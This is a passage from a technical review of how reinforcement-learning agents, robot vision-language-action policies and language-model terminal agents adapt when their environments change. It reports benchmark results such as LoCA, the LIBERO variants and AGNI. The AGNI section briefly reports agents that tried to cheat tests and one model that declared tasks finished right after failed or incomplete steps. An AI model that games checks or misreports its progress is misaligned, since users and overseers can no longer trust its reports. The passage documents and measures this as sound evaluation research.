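The three learned about equally fast in phase 1, so a comparison on an unchanging task would have shown no important difference.

The second method fails because it updates values only in the states it visits. In phase 2, it learns that the reward at T1 is now 1 but updates values only inside the zone around T1, so its values elsewhere still reflect the old reward of 4. Wan and colleagues think the same problem partly explains MuZero's result. MuZero stores a target value for each state it visits and later trains on these targets, so targets from outside the zone still reflect the old reward. They inferred this from MuZero's design and did not test a corrected version.

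The third method fails because its model's predictions are based on the old policy. The model predicts where the agent will be two steps after taking an action, which also depends on the agent's second step. During phase 1, that second step was nearly always towards T1, so the model learned that a step towards T2 usually leaves the agent back where it started. A planner that relies on this model therefore can't find a way to reach T2.

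Predicting further ahead can help a model learn a single task, but it makes the model slower to adapt when the environment changes. In the tests by van Seijen and colleagues, a model that looked one step ahead had a LoCA regret of 1,680, compared with 24,870 for two steps and 34,770 for five. The five-step model had learned the task fastest when it was trained without the earlier phases.

A partial update can also be worse than none. In phase 2, SARSA kept going to T1 and collected a reward of 1 each time, while the two non-adaptive planners mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing.

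### Old data and forgotten data

Two further failures appear when a neural network replaces the table. Wan and colleagues found them in PlaNet and in DreamerV2, which trains its policy on sequences generated by a learned model. Both agents controlled a simulated two-jointed arm from camera images, and targets in opposite corners served as T1 and T2. They learned phase 1 but failed phase 2.

The agents train their models on samples from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. When the researchers did not clear the buffer, it still held many records of T1 giving a reward of 4, and the models overestimated T1's new reward. In a later, similar experiment, DreamerV2 estimated the reward at about 2.5, the average for an equal mix of old and new samples. The old data also hurt performance in phase 3, when the agents could explore everywhere again. DreamerV2 stayed at the worse target even after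 much longer training.

When the researchers instead cleared the buffer at the change and refilled it with 50 episodes of random movement, DreamerV2 learned the correct reward for T1. But all the new data came from the zone around T1, and the model's predictions for the rest of the environment became completely wrong. This is called catastrophic forgetting: training a network on new data overwrites what it learned from older data. A large buffer therefore preserves errors about T1, but shrinking it to remove them also loses correct knowledge about T2.

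Wan and colleagues avoided all four failures with a simpler agent based on Dyna, a method that improves its values using experience generated by a model. They gave it a linear model in which learning about one state affects predictions for only a few others. This agent came close to the best possible return in phase 2 on Mountain Car. A version with neural networks did not, even with the best settings they tried.

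### Forgetting only what is nearby

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) changes which records the buffer deletes. An ordinary buffer deletes its oldest record when it is full. This one deletes the oldest record among those with states close to the new one, if it already holds enough of them. In phase 2, new records from around T1 replace the old ones from that area, and those from around T2 remain.

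The agent needs a measure of how close two states are. At the start of training it moves at random, and a network learns to give similar codes to states that are one action apart. The network then stays fixed, and the agent uses the distance between two codes as the distance between their states.

With this buffer, a neural-network version of Dyna passed the LoCA test on Mountain Car and on a small grid shown to the agent as an image. On Mountain Car, the buffer held about 30,000 records, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer. PlaNet and DreamerV2 also came close to the best return on the arm task, and DreamerV2 did the same on a version in which the targets moved between episodes. The earlier failures were therefore not inherent in these agents' networks or planning methods.

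On the small grid, agents with the two largest ordinary buffers also did well for a while in phase 2, then got worse. At first, their buffers held enough new records to correct T1's reward and enough old ones to preserve the rest. As training continued, the old records disappeared. A single test while they were doing well would have classed these agents as adaptive.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested only changes in reward, in environments that an agent could explore by moving randomly. They point out that a change in transitions can also alter the distances between states. For example, if a landslide closes a path, two places that were one step apart may now be far apart, but the fixed network would still treat them as neighbours.

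### Partial models and harder versions of the test

In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) divided the model as well as the data. Their agent groups states by reward and gives each group its own model, or its own reward predictor within a shared model. In every run it formed three groups: T1, T2 and all other states. When a classifier detects an unfamiliar reward, the agent deletes the old data for the affected group and retrains only that group's part of the model.

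They also made two harder versions of the LoCA test. LoCA1 adds random noise to every reward. LoCA2 adds the same noise and, in phase 2, a 0.2 chance of slipping in the zone around T1. Agents with partial models passed the original test and adapted much faster than agents with local forgetting, and results were similar on both harder versions. Separate models used three times the memory and computing time of an ordinary agent, while separate reward predictors added almost no memory or computing time.

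LoCA2 is a weaker test of changed transitions than it appears. After the change, the agent with a shared model freezes everything except one reward predictor, so it cannot learn that the zone has become slippery. It still does well, presumably because slipping inside a zone it can't leave has little effect on whether it should head for T2. The grouping also suits this test unusually well, because the changed reward shows which group needs retraining. A detector of unfamiliar rewards would miss a blocked path with no reward on it.

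### Newer world-model agents

Several studies from 2026 use DreamerV3, DreamerV2's successor, and let it move freely after a change. In *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026) altered the motors of a simulated two-legged walker. One agent trained on its full history and another only on its latest 10,000 transitions. The table gives their average returns over the 90,000 frames after the change, from five runs each.

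| Change | Full history | Recent data only |
|---|---|---|
| All motors permanently at half strength | 177 | 323 |
| One motor permanently dead | 232 | 404 |
| Motors alternate between full and half strength | 481 | 290 |
| No change | 936 | 735 |

Old data hurt performance after a large permanent change but helped when the old conditions returned. No baseline agent was trained with weak motors from the start, so the unavoidable part of the drop is unknown. But a third agent, which kept a more varied sample of its history, scored 387 with weak motors, so at least 210 points of the first agent's loss were avoidable.

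Yang and colleagues explain the trade-off with the simpler problem of estimating one number from nₒ old and n_f new observations. If the true number has moved by M and each observation has noise variance σ², the best weight on the old average is

β⋆ = (σ² / n_f) / (M² + σ² / nₒ + σ² / n_f)

Suppose the traveller has records of 100 old crossings of the bridge and 5 new ones, with a noise variance of 0.2. If the bridge's chance of holding has fallen by 0.05, the old records should get 90% of the weight. If it has fallen by 0.35, they should get only 24%. The walker showed the same pattern. Discarding old data hurt when the motors kept 60% of their strength and helped when they kept 50%.

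The benefit of discarding old data also depended on the learning method. TD-MPC2, another agent that learns a model, still scored nearly 800 with its full history after one motor failed. Discarding old data raised its score by only 8 points, which is within the noise.

In *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026), a DreamerV3 agent that kept its full history did not recover within 90,000 frames after gravity doubled. Over the last 60,000 frames, it averaged 256, compared with 459 for an agent that discarded most of its old data at the change. When gravity rose by only half, the agent with the full history recovered to about 900, roughly its earlier level, while the one that discarded data levelled off near 716. The three runs for each condition started from the same trained agent, so they show little about how much results vary between agents.

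An agent may also get worse at an earlier task even if its model of that task stays accurate. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained DreamerV3 on four small grid tasks in sequence and kept all its data. By the end, its average return on the second task was between 0.25 and 0.51 in the three runs, below the passing score of 0.6. The actor, the network that chooses actions, had changed, but the model still distinguished success from failure on that task as well as it had originally.

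Nijjer then froze the model and retrained only the actor on imagined episodes. DreamerV3's usual training method did not restore the lost skill in any of the three runs. Imitating the best quarter of the imagined episodes restored it in all three, without new experience. These were small tasks with few runs, but they show that an agent can have the knowledge it needs and still act badly.

Other results concern whether agents remember whole tasks. *ARROW* (2026) reports that a buffer designed to keep a representative sample of past data almost eliminated forgetting between two rounds of training, while DreamerV3 with the same amount of memory still forgot. The survey *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) concludes that the methods it reviews have not been shown to let an agent update outdated knowledge while keeping what remains true, an ability that the LoCA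 test measures in its simplest form.

### Loss of plasticity

Even with the right data, an agent may recover slowly because its network has become worse at learning. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* measures it by giving a copy of the network a small new learning task. The targets are the network's current outputs plus random offsets, and

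plasticity = (error before training − error after training) / error before training

If a fixed number of training steps reduces the error from 0.5 to 0.1, plasticity is 0.8. If the error stays at 0.5, plasticity is 0.

Much of the evidence comes from experiments that reset the network. Nikishin and colleagues found in 2022 that agents overfit to their earliest experience, and that periodically resetting the network's weights to random values improved learning on standard tasks. The agent kept its replay buffer after each reset, so the improvement suggests that the old network had partly limited what the agent could learn from the same data.

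The October 2026 study tested whether noise makes the problem worse. It used soft actor-critic (SAC), a trial-and-error method, to train agents on three simulated bodies: a humanoid, a four-legged robot and a simpler walker. Some agents had their networks reset every 200,000 steps, some used layer normalisation (which keeps a network's signals within a steady range), and some used both. Resets helped on the two harder bodies, and their overall advantage grew with the noise in the agent's observations. On the four-legged robot, most runs that learned almost nothing had also lost nearly all their plasticity. On the walker, however, noise tended to preserve plasticity, and agents with more plasticity did slightly worse.

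The study identifies unstable value learning as the main failure in the hardest settings. SAC, like Q-learning, trains each value estimate towards a target that includes another of its own estimates. Suppose raising the estimate for one state by 1 also raises the estimate for the next state by 1.05, because the network represents the two states similarly. At γ = 0.99, the first state's target then rises by 1.04, more than the original increase, so the estimates can keep growing without any new reward. With the highest observation noise, SAC's values grew this way on the four-legged robot, and training did not recover.

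Values did not grow comparably on the humanoid, although all four types of agent ended up with similar scores on it at the highest noise level. The evidence for the claim about the hardest settings therefore comes mostly from one of the two difficult bodies. The noise level also stayed constant during each run, so the study shows how a network can lose the ability to learn, but not how much this slows recovery after a shift.

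### Values that go out of date

Resets restore a network's ability to learn but do not remove outdated data. Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Space-sampled Value Decay*, studied environments that drift during training, such as Mountain Car with an engine that gradually weakens. DQN kept high values for places it no longer reached. If the correct value of an action changes by at most Δ per step, and the agent last updated its estimate τ steps ago with an error of ε, the error can now be as large as

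|ε| + Δτ

Their remedy repeatedly picks random states and moves their values a little towards a neutral baseline, so that an estimate fades unless new experience supports it. This improved DQN and SAC on all six changing tasks and gave higher average returns than periodic resets on each. PPO, which trains only on fresh data, did best on three of the six but failed to learn one of the others. Fading helps only if the baseline is closer to the truth than the old estimate, and an agent usually can't know whether it is.

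### Dynamic regret

Theorists ask how much an agent must lose in total while it follows a changing environment. Dynamic regret adds up the agent's regret at each time t:

dynamic regret = Σ (V⋆ₜ − V^πₜ), summed from t = 1 to T

Here V⋆ₜ is the best value achievable in the environment at time t, and V^πₜ is the value of the agent's policy at that time.

A simple case shows how the possible loss depends on the amount of change. A traveller chooses one of two routes on each of T trips and receives a reward between 0 and 1 each time. The total variation, B, is the sum over consecutive trips of the larger of the two routes' changes in average reward. The traveller forgets everything and starts learning again every W trips.

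In an unchanging world, a good learner loses about √W over W trips while it finds the better route. With T/W restarts, this comes to T/√W. Changes between restarts add up to about WB, because a change can mislead the traveller until the next restart. Frequent restarts increase the first loss and rare ones increase the second. The best compromise is a W of about (T/B)^(2/3), which gives

dynamic regret ≤ a constant × B^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

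The bound on the average loss per trip is proportional to (B/T)^(1/3), the cube root of the average variation. If the total variation B stays fixed while the number of trips T grows, the average loss shrinks towards zero. If the environment keeps changing at the same rate, the bound does not shrink however long the traveller learns. The bound would halve only if the environment changed one-eighth as fast.

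Suppose the bridge's chance of holding switches between 0.95 and 0.6 every ten trips, while the road is always worth 0.8. The variation averages 0.035 per trip, so even with a constant of 1 the bound allows a loss of about 0.33 per trip. A traveller who never learns and always takes the road loses 0.15 on half the trips, an average of 0.075 per trip.

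## Robot policies tested on altered tasks

Robots that follow written instructions usually run policies that are frozen after training, even though someone may later move a camera or rearrange a table.

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a policy that maps camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", to a robot's movements. Engineers usually start with a model already trained to relate images to text, then train it to imitate recorded demonstrations. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, divides the range of each dimension of movement into 256 steps and predicts one step for each dimension in turn, as a language model predicts words. Many later models predict a chunk of several movements at once. Some also receive images from a camera on the robot's wrist, or sensor readings of the arm's position.

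Researchers often compare these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Its standard test has 40 tasks in four suites of ten, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Tasks in the Long suite have several steps, such as putting two pots on a stove. By 2025, several models succeeded in more than 95% of attempts.

That score is weaker evidence than it appears, because the test tasks are nearly identical to the training tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) points out that the instruction, objects, surroundings and goal are all the same. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts a person can hardly see. A policy that had memorised one movement per task could therefore score well.

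### Seven changes to familiar tasks

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) tested ten VLA models, changing one of seven factors at a time. The table gives success rates in percent for three of the models and the average drop in percentage points for all ten.

| Factor changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 | – |
| Camera view | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 | 62 |
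| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 | 60 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 | 40 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 | 30 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 | 30 |
| Instruction wording | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 | 25 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 | 23 |

The camera changes ranged from a turn of 2 degrees to a move of up to 75 degrees around the scene, though Fei and colleagues describe the changes as modest. The researchers avoided much of the loss by training a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 extra demonstrations, which they made by replaying LIBERO's recorded movements in altered scenes. Its success rate under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Under altered starting poses it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%, probably because the extra demonstrations did not vary the starting pose.

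The researchers also tested what the models relied on. When they replaced all camera images with black frames, success fell to nearly zero. When they blacked out only the fixed camera, three models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. The wrist camera's close view changes little with the lighting, which helps explain why those models coped well with lighting changes. Several models also coped well with extra objects on the table but did much worse when the target object moved, so they had probably learned to reach for a particular position instead of identifying the object.

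Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each pair of changes, and its success was consistently lower than it would have been if the two changes had independent effects. For example, if one change alone leaves 80% of normal success and another leaves 75%, independent effects would leave 0.80 × 0.75, or 60%, when both are present. Tests of one change at a time may therefore underestimate the loss on a robot whose camera, table and lighting all differ from those in training.

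### Moved objects and new tasks

In LIBERO-PRO, Zhou and colleagues moved objects further, changed their appearance and surroundings, reworded instructions, and assigned different tasks. The new tasks involved only actions and objects from the models' training data.

On the Goal suite, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded after the objects had moved, and they almost always failed when the task changed. π0.5, a successor to π0, succeeded in 38% of attempts with moved objects, but its success rate was 0% on five of the ten tasks and at least 88% on three others.

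The researchers replaced the target object with an unrelated one, moved it, removed it, or turned the instruction into nonsense. In each case, the recordings showed the arm following nearly the same path as before, even when there was nothing to pick up.

### When stability is a sign of brittleness

The same models performed almost as well when Zhou and colleagues restyled the objects or reworded the instructions. On most of the Goal tasks, OpenVLA still succeeded at least 96% of the time with a reworded instruction. A policy that ignores the instruction would get the same result, so this result alone doesn't establish robustness.

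A traveller who never reads the sign at a bridge will behave the same way whether someone repaints the sign or changes it to "closed". Ignoring the sign is harmful only in the second case, so only that case shows whether the traveller reads signs.

When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as usual on the Object suite but much worse on the Long suite. Its success rate fell almost to zero when they named a different target in the same scene. For example, when told to pick up the butter, the model picked up the alphabet soup, as it had in training. If a scene always comes with the same task in training, a model can choose the movement from the image alone and ignore the instruction.

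A test of robustness to instructions therefore needs both a change that should leave the robot's movement the same and a change that should alter it. High scores on the first kind of change count as robustness only if the policy also passes the second. An average over both can hide failure on the second, especially if the benchmark contains many reworded instructions and few new tasks.

### Misconfigured hardware

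In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks the same and changed the robot's hardware and set-up. They tested nine VLA models with eleven kinds of fault, each at five levels. The faults included a twisted camera, a moved base, worn gripper pads, and commands that the arm carries out too strongly. The table gives the average success of the eight models tested on all four suites, with two of the faults as examples.

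| Level | Camera twisted by | Robot's base moved by | Average success, all faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0° | 0 cm | 0.93 |
| 1 | 2° | 1 cm | 0.91 |
| 2 | 5° | 2 cm | 0.85 |
| 3 | 10° | 5 cm | 0.77 |
| 4 | 15° | 10 cm | 0.59 |
| 5 | 25° | 15 cm | 0.51 |

The researchers also checked whether the altered tasks were still feasible. In one fault, the arm carries out every command in a direction rotated by up to 25 degrees. They replayed human demonstrations with the commands rotated the other way, and these succeeded about as often as they did without the fault. A controller with information about the fault could therefore have avoided the loss, but the policies had no such information.

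Some of the models' apparent robustness again came from unused inputs. Errors in the arm's reported position had no effect on two models, NORA and MolmoAct, because their software never passes that position to the network. OpenVLA-OFT receives the reported position but hardly uses it, and its success on the Spatial suite stayed at 97% even when the position was completely wrong. When Cui and colleagues instead added errors of 2 cm to the position estimate that the arm's controller uses, success fell from 96% to 47%. A faulty sensor in a real arm would probably affect both the reported position and the controller's estimate, so the tests that altered only the reported position understate the danger.

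They also tested the version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on LIBERO-Plus's altered scenes. It succeeded in 79% of attempts when the camera was moved, compared with 59% for the ordinary version. It did no better than the ordinary version when the wrist camera was twisted or the commands were rotated, which its extra training had not covered. The extra training had taught it to handle particular changes, with little sign of a more general ability.

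### Equal scores before a change

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models under 22 kinds of change to the images, instructions, reported arm position, commands and surroundings. Although GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both succeeded in 95% of unaltered attempts, GR00T-N1.7 succeeded in 57.4% of altered attempts and AVA-VLA in 49.7%.

OpenVLA-OFT kept about two-thirds of its normal success when the researchers reworded the instruction, made it vague or added typing errors. It kept only 0.5% when they added a single distracting clause, while most of the other models kept 60% to 73%. So OpenVLA-OFT does respond to text, even though it could succeed on the Object suite without the instruction.

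The overall size of the losses in LIBERO-MOR is harder to trust. Even the mildest changes often left models with only 60% to 75% of their normal success, and for some models stronger versions did little further harm. Noise in the arm's reported hand position left the seven models with an average of 39% of their normal success, whereas similar noise barely affected most models in LIBERO-RIG. π0.5 kept only about two-thirds of its normal success under changed instructions, although it had performed well with reworded instructions in LIBERO-PRO. The altered runs may have differed from the unaltered ones in some unintended way. That would inflate the drops, but it would not easily explain why one clause makes two of the models fail but not the other five.

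### Whether severity levels are comparable

"Level 3" means different things in different benchmarks, and even for different faults within the same benchmark. In LIBERO-RIG, it can mean a camera twist of 10 degrees, a 4 cm change in table height, or a control loop running at 50 cycles per second instead of 20. Cui and colleagues warn that the levels can be used to compare models under the same fault, but not to compare faults with each other. Their finding that changes in camera position hurt performance most at level 3 therefore depends partly on how far they chose to move the camera.

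Changes to the control rate don't make the task steadily harder from one level to the next. The five levels are 25, 10, 50, 5 and 100 cycles per second, so level 4 is a quarter of the normal rate. Average success at that rate was 0.15, because the arm moves much further than usual before the next command. Without the control-rate fault, the overall average at level 4 would be about 0.64 instead of 0.59.

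Fei and colleagues define difficulty by how their four reference models performed. The easiest level contains tasks that all four solved, and the hardest contains tasks that none solved. The reference models' success must therefore fall as the level rises. These levels help identify tasks that most models fail, but they don't show how sensitive a policy is to a given amount of change.

Tolerances in physical units are more useful to someone setting up a robot. At a threshold of 80% success, π0.5 tolerated a 15-degree camera twist and a 5 cm shift of the robot's base in LIBERO-RIG. Another model, X-VLA, tolerated only a 2-degree twist but a 10 cm shift. Whether camera or base tolerance matters more depends on how often cameras slip and bases move, which the benchmarks do not measure.

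### Robots controlled by reasoning models

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, tried a different kind of policy. They took Qwen3.8-27B, a general model that reads images and reasons in text, and trained it by trial and error on LIBERO without demonstrations. Before each move, the model looks at the camera images, reasons about the task and chooses the next position for the robot's hand. It can also see its earlier moves, so it can detect a failed grasp and try again even though its parameters are frozen.

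Training raised its success rate on standard LIBERO from 1.6% to 74.4%, still well below π0.5's 96.9%. The comparison changes under LIBERO-PRO's alterations. The table shows those success rates as percentages, averaged over the four suites.

| Change | π0.5 | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 74.4 |
| Instruction reworded | 95.8 | 73.3 |
| Objects restyled | 96.0 | 60.2 |
| Objects' positions swapped | 20.8 | 57.5 |
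| New task in a familiar scene | 0.75 | 57.4 |

π0.5 passes the part of the instruction test that leaves the movement alone and fails the part that changes it. The reasoning model passes both much of the time. Its 57.4% also shows that the new tasks were feasible, so more than half of π0.5's 96-point drop was avoidable. If a robot faced only standard tasks and new tasks in familiar scenes, the reasoning model would succeed more often overall once new tasks made up more than about 28% of the total.

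On LIBERO-Plus, where the task stays the same, the reasoning model had no such advantage. It lost 12.2 points, and π0.5 lost 11.2. Altered starting poses lowered the reasoning model's score most, by 36.5 points.

Tang and colleagues took π0.5's results from earlier papers instead of running it themselves, so small differences between the two policies may come from the test set-up. The gap on new tasks is far too large to be explained that way. Tang and colleagues suggest that reasoning about the task generalises better than imitating demonstrations, but the two policies also differ in size, original training and how they command the arm, and the experiment does not separate these possible causes.

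The reasoning also makes the robot slow. Each move takes about 4.3 seconds of computation on a fast processor. With shorter reasoning, the model's success on standard LIBERO fell to 21.9%. On the Long suite, a third of its attempts ended because it reached its limit on text and images. Tang and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which reached 80.6% and 76.2% at their highest reasoning settings. They ran these two only on the standard tasks, so the results don't measure their robustness.

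### How much changed between 2025 and 2026

*RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a VLA model called ABot-M0 on standard LIBERO alone. It succeeded in 96.75% of standard attempts and in 80.0% of attempts across all 10,030 variants in LIBERO-Plus. The best model of this kind in the original study reached 69.6%. The table lists these and other results in percent.

| Model | Trained on altered scenes | Standard LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
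|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | No | 97.1 | 69.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with extra training | Yes | – | 79.5 |
| π0.5 | No | 96.9 | 85.7 |
| ABot-M0 | No | 96.75 | 80.0 |
| FastWAM* | No | 97.0 | 55.3 |
| ImageWAM* | No | 92.9 | 65.3 |
| ImageWAM, new training goal* | No | 96.75 | 80.0 |
| Reasoning model | No | 74.4 | 62.2 |

(* Tested on 15% of the variants.)

Overall, ABot-M0 matched the version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on altered scenes, but the two had different weaknesses. With changed cameras, ABot-M0 succeeded in 66% of attempts and the retrained model in 93%. With changed starting poses, ABot-M0 succeeded in 61% and the retrained model in 30%. Ma and colleagues report one training run and one attempt per variant, so another run of the same method could score somewhat differently.

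π0.5 complicates any story of steady progress. Its standard LIBERO scores date from September 2025, a month before LIBERO-Plus appeared, yet a later test gave it a higher LIBERO-Plus score than ABot-M0. Fei and colleagues had not included it among their ten models. Part of the apparent improvement since 2025 therefore comes from which models the first study happened to test.

The starred results come from *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used 1,506 randomly drawn variants. The score on a sample of that size should usually be within about 2.5 points of the score on the full set, so sampling error does not explain why FastWAM scored 25 points below ABot-M0. The two models' standard scores do not explain the gap either, because they were almost the same.

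Yu and colleagues also show that training can change robustness while a model's design stays the same. ImageWAM originally learned to generate a picture of the scene a moment later. When they trained it to predict a compressed description of that future scene instead, its LIBERO-Plus score rose from 65.3% to 80.0%. That score is the best of five versions of the new training goal, so the optimizer's curse probably inflates it slightly. The other four versions also beat the original, scoring between 69.7% and 76.4%, so picking the best one does not explain the whole gain.

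Choosing designs by their benchmark scores becomes a larger problem as a benchmark ages. LIBERO-Plus has been public since October 2025, and a developer who keeps whichever design scores best on it is tuning to its particular cameras and lighting, even without training on them. LIBERO-PRO, LIBERO-RIG and LIBERO-MOR test other changes, but all four benchmarks alter the same 40 simulated tasks. Better scores on all of them could still reflect knowledge specific to LIBERO, and simulated tests do not establish how well a policy would work on a physical robot.

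## Language-model agents in altered software environments

Like the reasoning model that controlled a robot arm, language-model agents that work on computers are frozen policies that can adapt within an episode. A terminal agent receives a written task, writes a command, reads the output, and chooses its next command based on the whole exchange so far. Other agents call tools, such as a function that looks up a customer's order, by writing the tool's name and arguments in a set format. A program around the model, called a harness, carries out each action and returns the result.

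The task description rarely covers everything about the computer, so the agent's strategy depends on unstated assumptions. An agent asked to save a report in /workspace will probably write the file there, assuming that the directory is writable. If someone has made it read-only, the command fails, but the agent can still finish the task if it works out why and restores write access.

### How AGNI breaks a working strategy

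Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, introduced AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), a system that creates such changes automatically. A change picked at random would often make no difference to the agent or make the task impossible, so AGNI starts from a run that succeeded. The language model GPT-5.5 does the work at each stage:

1. It attempts the original task eight times. AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails.
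2. It reads the attempts and lists the assumptions behind them: what the agent expected to find, which tools it expected to work, what it expected to be allowed to do, and how it expected the computer to respond.
3. It proposes a change that makes one assumption false, alters the environment, and writes a new reference solution. The instruction and the success criterion stay the same.
4. AGNI runs both reference solutions in the altered environment. It keeps the change only if the new solution succeeds and the original one fails.
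5. GPT-5.5 attempts the altered task eight times, and at least one attempt must succeed. Every successful attempt has to include a genuine response to the change, and AGNI discards the task if any attempt tries to cheat the test.

In one task, the agent had to start a server in the background. Agents usually did this with nohup, a standard command that keeps a program running after the terminal closes. AGNI added a script that intercepts the command and refuses to start the server. In one attempt, GPT-5.4-mini read the log, identified nohup as the obstacle and started the server without it. In another, it kept trying commands that used nohup and never got the server running.

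Some changes produce no error message. In a task to count warnings in log files, AGNI stored the files in a different text encoding, which put extra zero bytes between the letters, so ordinary searches found nothing. GPT-5.4-mini treated the zero counts as suspicious, inspected the raw bytes and decoded the files. GPT-5.5, generally the stronger model, also treated the counts as suspicious, but it repeated the same kind of search and reported the zero counts anyway.

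### Three measures and seven models

Singh and colleagues compare an agent's success rate on the original task (P_base), on the altered task (P_novel), and on the altered task when the instruction states what has changed (P_disc). The disclosed version gives no advice on how to respond. The three measures are

adaptation gap = P_base − P_novel

disclosure gain = P_disc − P_novel

recovery fraction = disclosure gain / adaptation gap

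If an agent's success rate is 80% in the original environment, 50% after a change it isn't told about and 71% when it is told, its adaptation gap is 30 points, its disclosure gain is 21 points and its recovery fraction is 0.7. The adaptation gap includes any difficulty that the change adds for every agent. The disclosure gain compares the agent with an informed one to estimate how much of the drop better information would have avoided.

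The researchers tested seven models on 140 altered tasks from Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. Each model attempted each task five times. The table gives success rates in percent before and after the change.

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
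| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

Agents that do better on the original tasks tend to lose less when the environment changes, but their original skill does not fully determine how well they adapt. On Endless Terminals, the four best models lost 22 points on average, and the other three lost 42. However, GPT-5.4-mini started 5 points above DeepSeek-V4-Flash and lost 32.6 points, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 15.1. GPT-5.4-mini ran at high reasoning effort, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran with reasoning switched off.

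Raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success rate by 9 points on the original tasks and by 20 on the altered ones. Kimi-2.6 did best on the altered tasks at medium effort and slightly worse at high effort.

Measuring the drop in score in points can make a weak model look adaptable. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3 lost about half as many points as GPT-5.4-mini, but its 14.3-point loss was two-thirds of its own original score.

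### Seeing a problem without diagnosing it

On Endless Terminals, disclosure recovered an average of 71.7% of the adaptation gap, ranging from 59.2% to 82.1% across models. Most of the loss therefore came from the agents' lack of knowledge about the environment. The rest came from the added difficulty of the altered tasks and from failures to act on accurate information.

Disclosure tells the agent both that something has changed and what it is. Singh and colleagues did not test agents that knew only that something had changed, so the recovery fraction cannot separate a failure to notice from a failure to diagnose. To separate the two, they had GPT-5.5 label each turn of the agents' transcripts. GPT-5.5 recognised that something was wrong in 80.6% of runs and Grok-4.20 in 80.0%. However, GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5% of runs, compared with 55.3% for Grok-4.20, and found a way around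 it in 77.5%, compared with 47.1%.

Grok-4.20 repeated a failed approach at least once in 40.7% of runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. Mistral-Large-3 declared the task finished immediately after a failed or incomplete step in 31% of runs. Every model succeeded more often when it diagnosed the problem before changing its strategy. For GPT-5.4-mini, the success rates were 86% with a diagnosis and 59% without one.

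These labels probably overstate the difference between the models somewhat. The judge could count a diagnosis only if it appeared in the agent's text or actions, and Grok-4.20 ran in non-reasoning mode, so it may have written less for the judge to read. GPT-5.5 also judged its own transcripts. But the repeated commands are easier to verify than an unstated diagnosis, and they suggest that the weaker agents often saw the error and failed to use it.

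### What the selection of tasks does to the results

AGNI keeps only changes that break the original reference solution, so it excludes most software updates, which do not break a given task. The adaptation gap therefore measures how agents respond to a damaging change but does not measure how often they will meet one. If such a change affected one task in fifty, a drop of 30.7 points on the affected tasks would lower overall success by about 0.6 points.

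The average gap also depends on the mix of mild and severe changes in the test sets. The researchers grouped the altered tasks by how much each change had lowered the performance of GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller model in separate test runs, then sampled across the groups.

Using GPT-5.5 as the solver has two opposite effects. First, AGNI drops an altered task if GPT-5.5 fails all eight attempts, which removes many of the hardest tasks. A task that GPT-5.5 would solve 10% of the time has a 43% chance of being dropped. This favours GPT-5.5, and the adaptation gap would probably be larger if those tasks had stayed in. Second, the changes target GPT-5.5's own strategies, which could give an advantage to models that work differently. This effect appears small, since agents used the altered part of the environment in 90.7% to 99.0% of runs across the models and test sets, and at most 2.7% of successful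 runs avoided it.

GPT-5.5 also rated how plausible the 345 changes were. It gave 72% of them at least 4 out of 5, but only 27 received a 5, the score for documented or widely recognised failures, which may still be rare.

### Renamed tools

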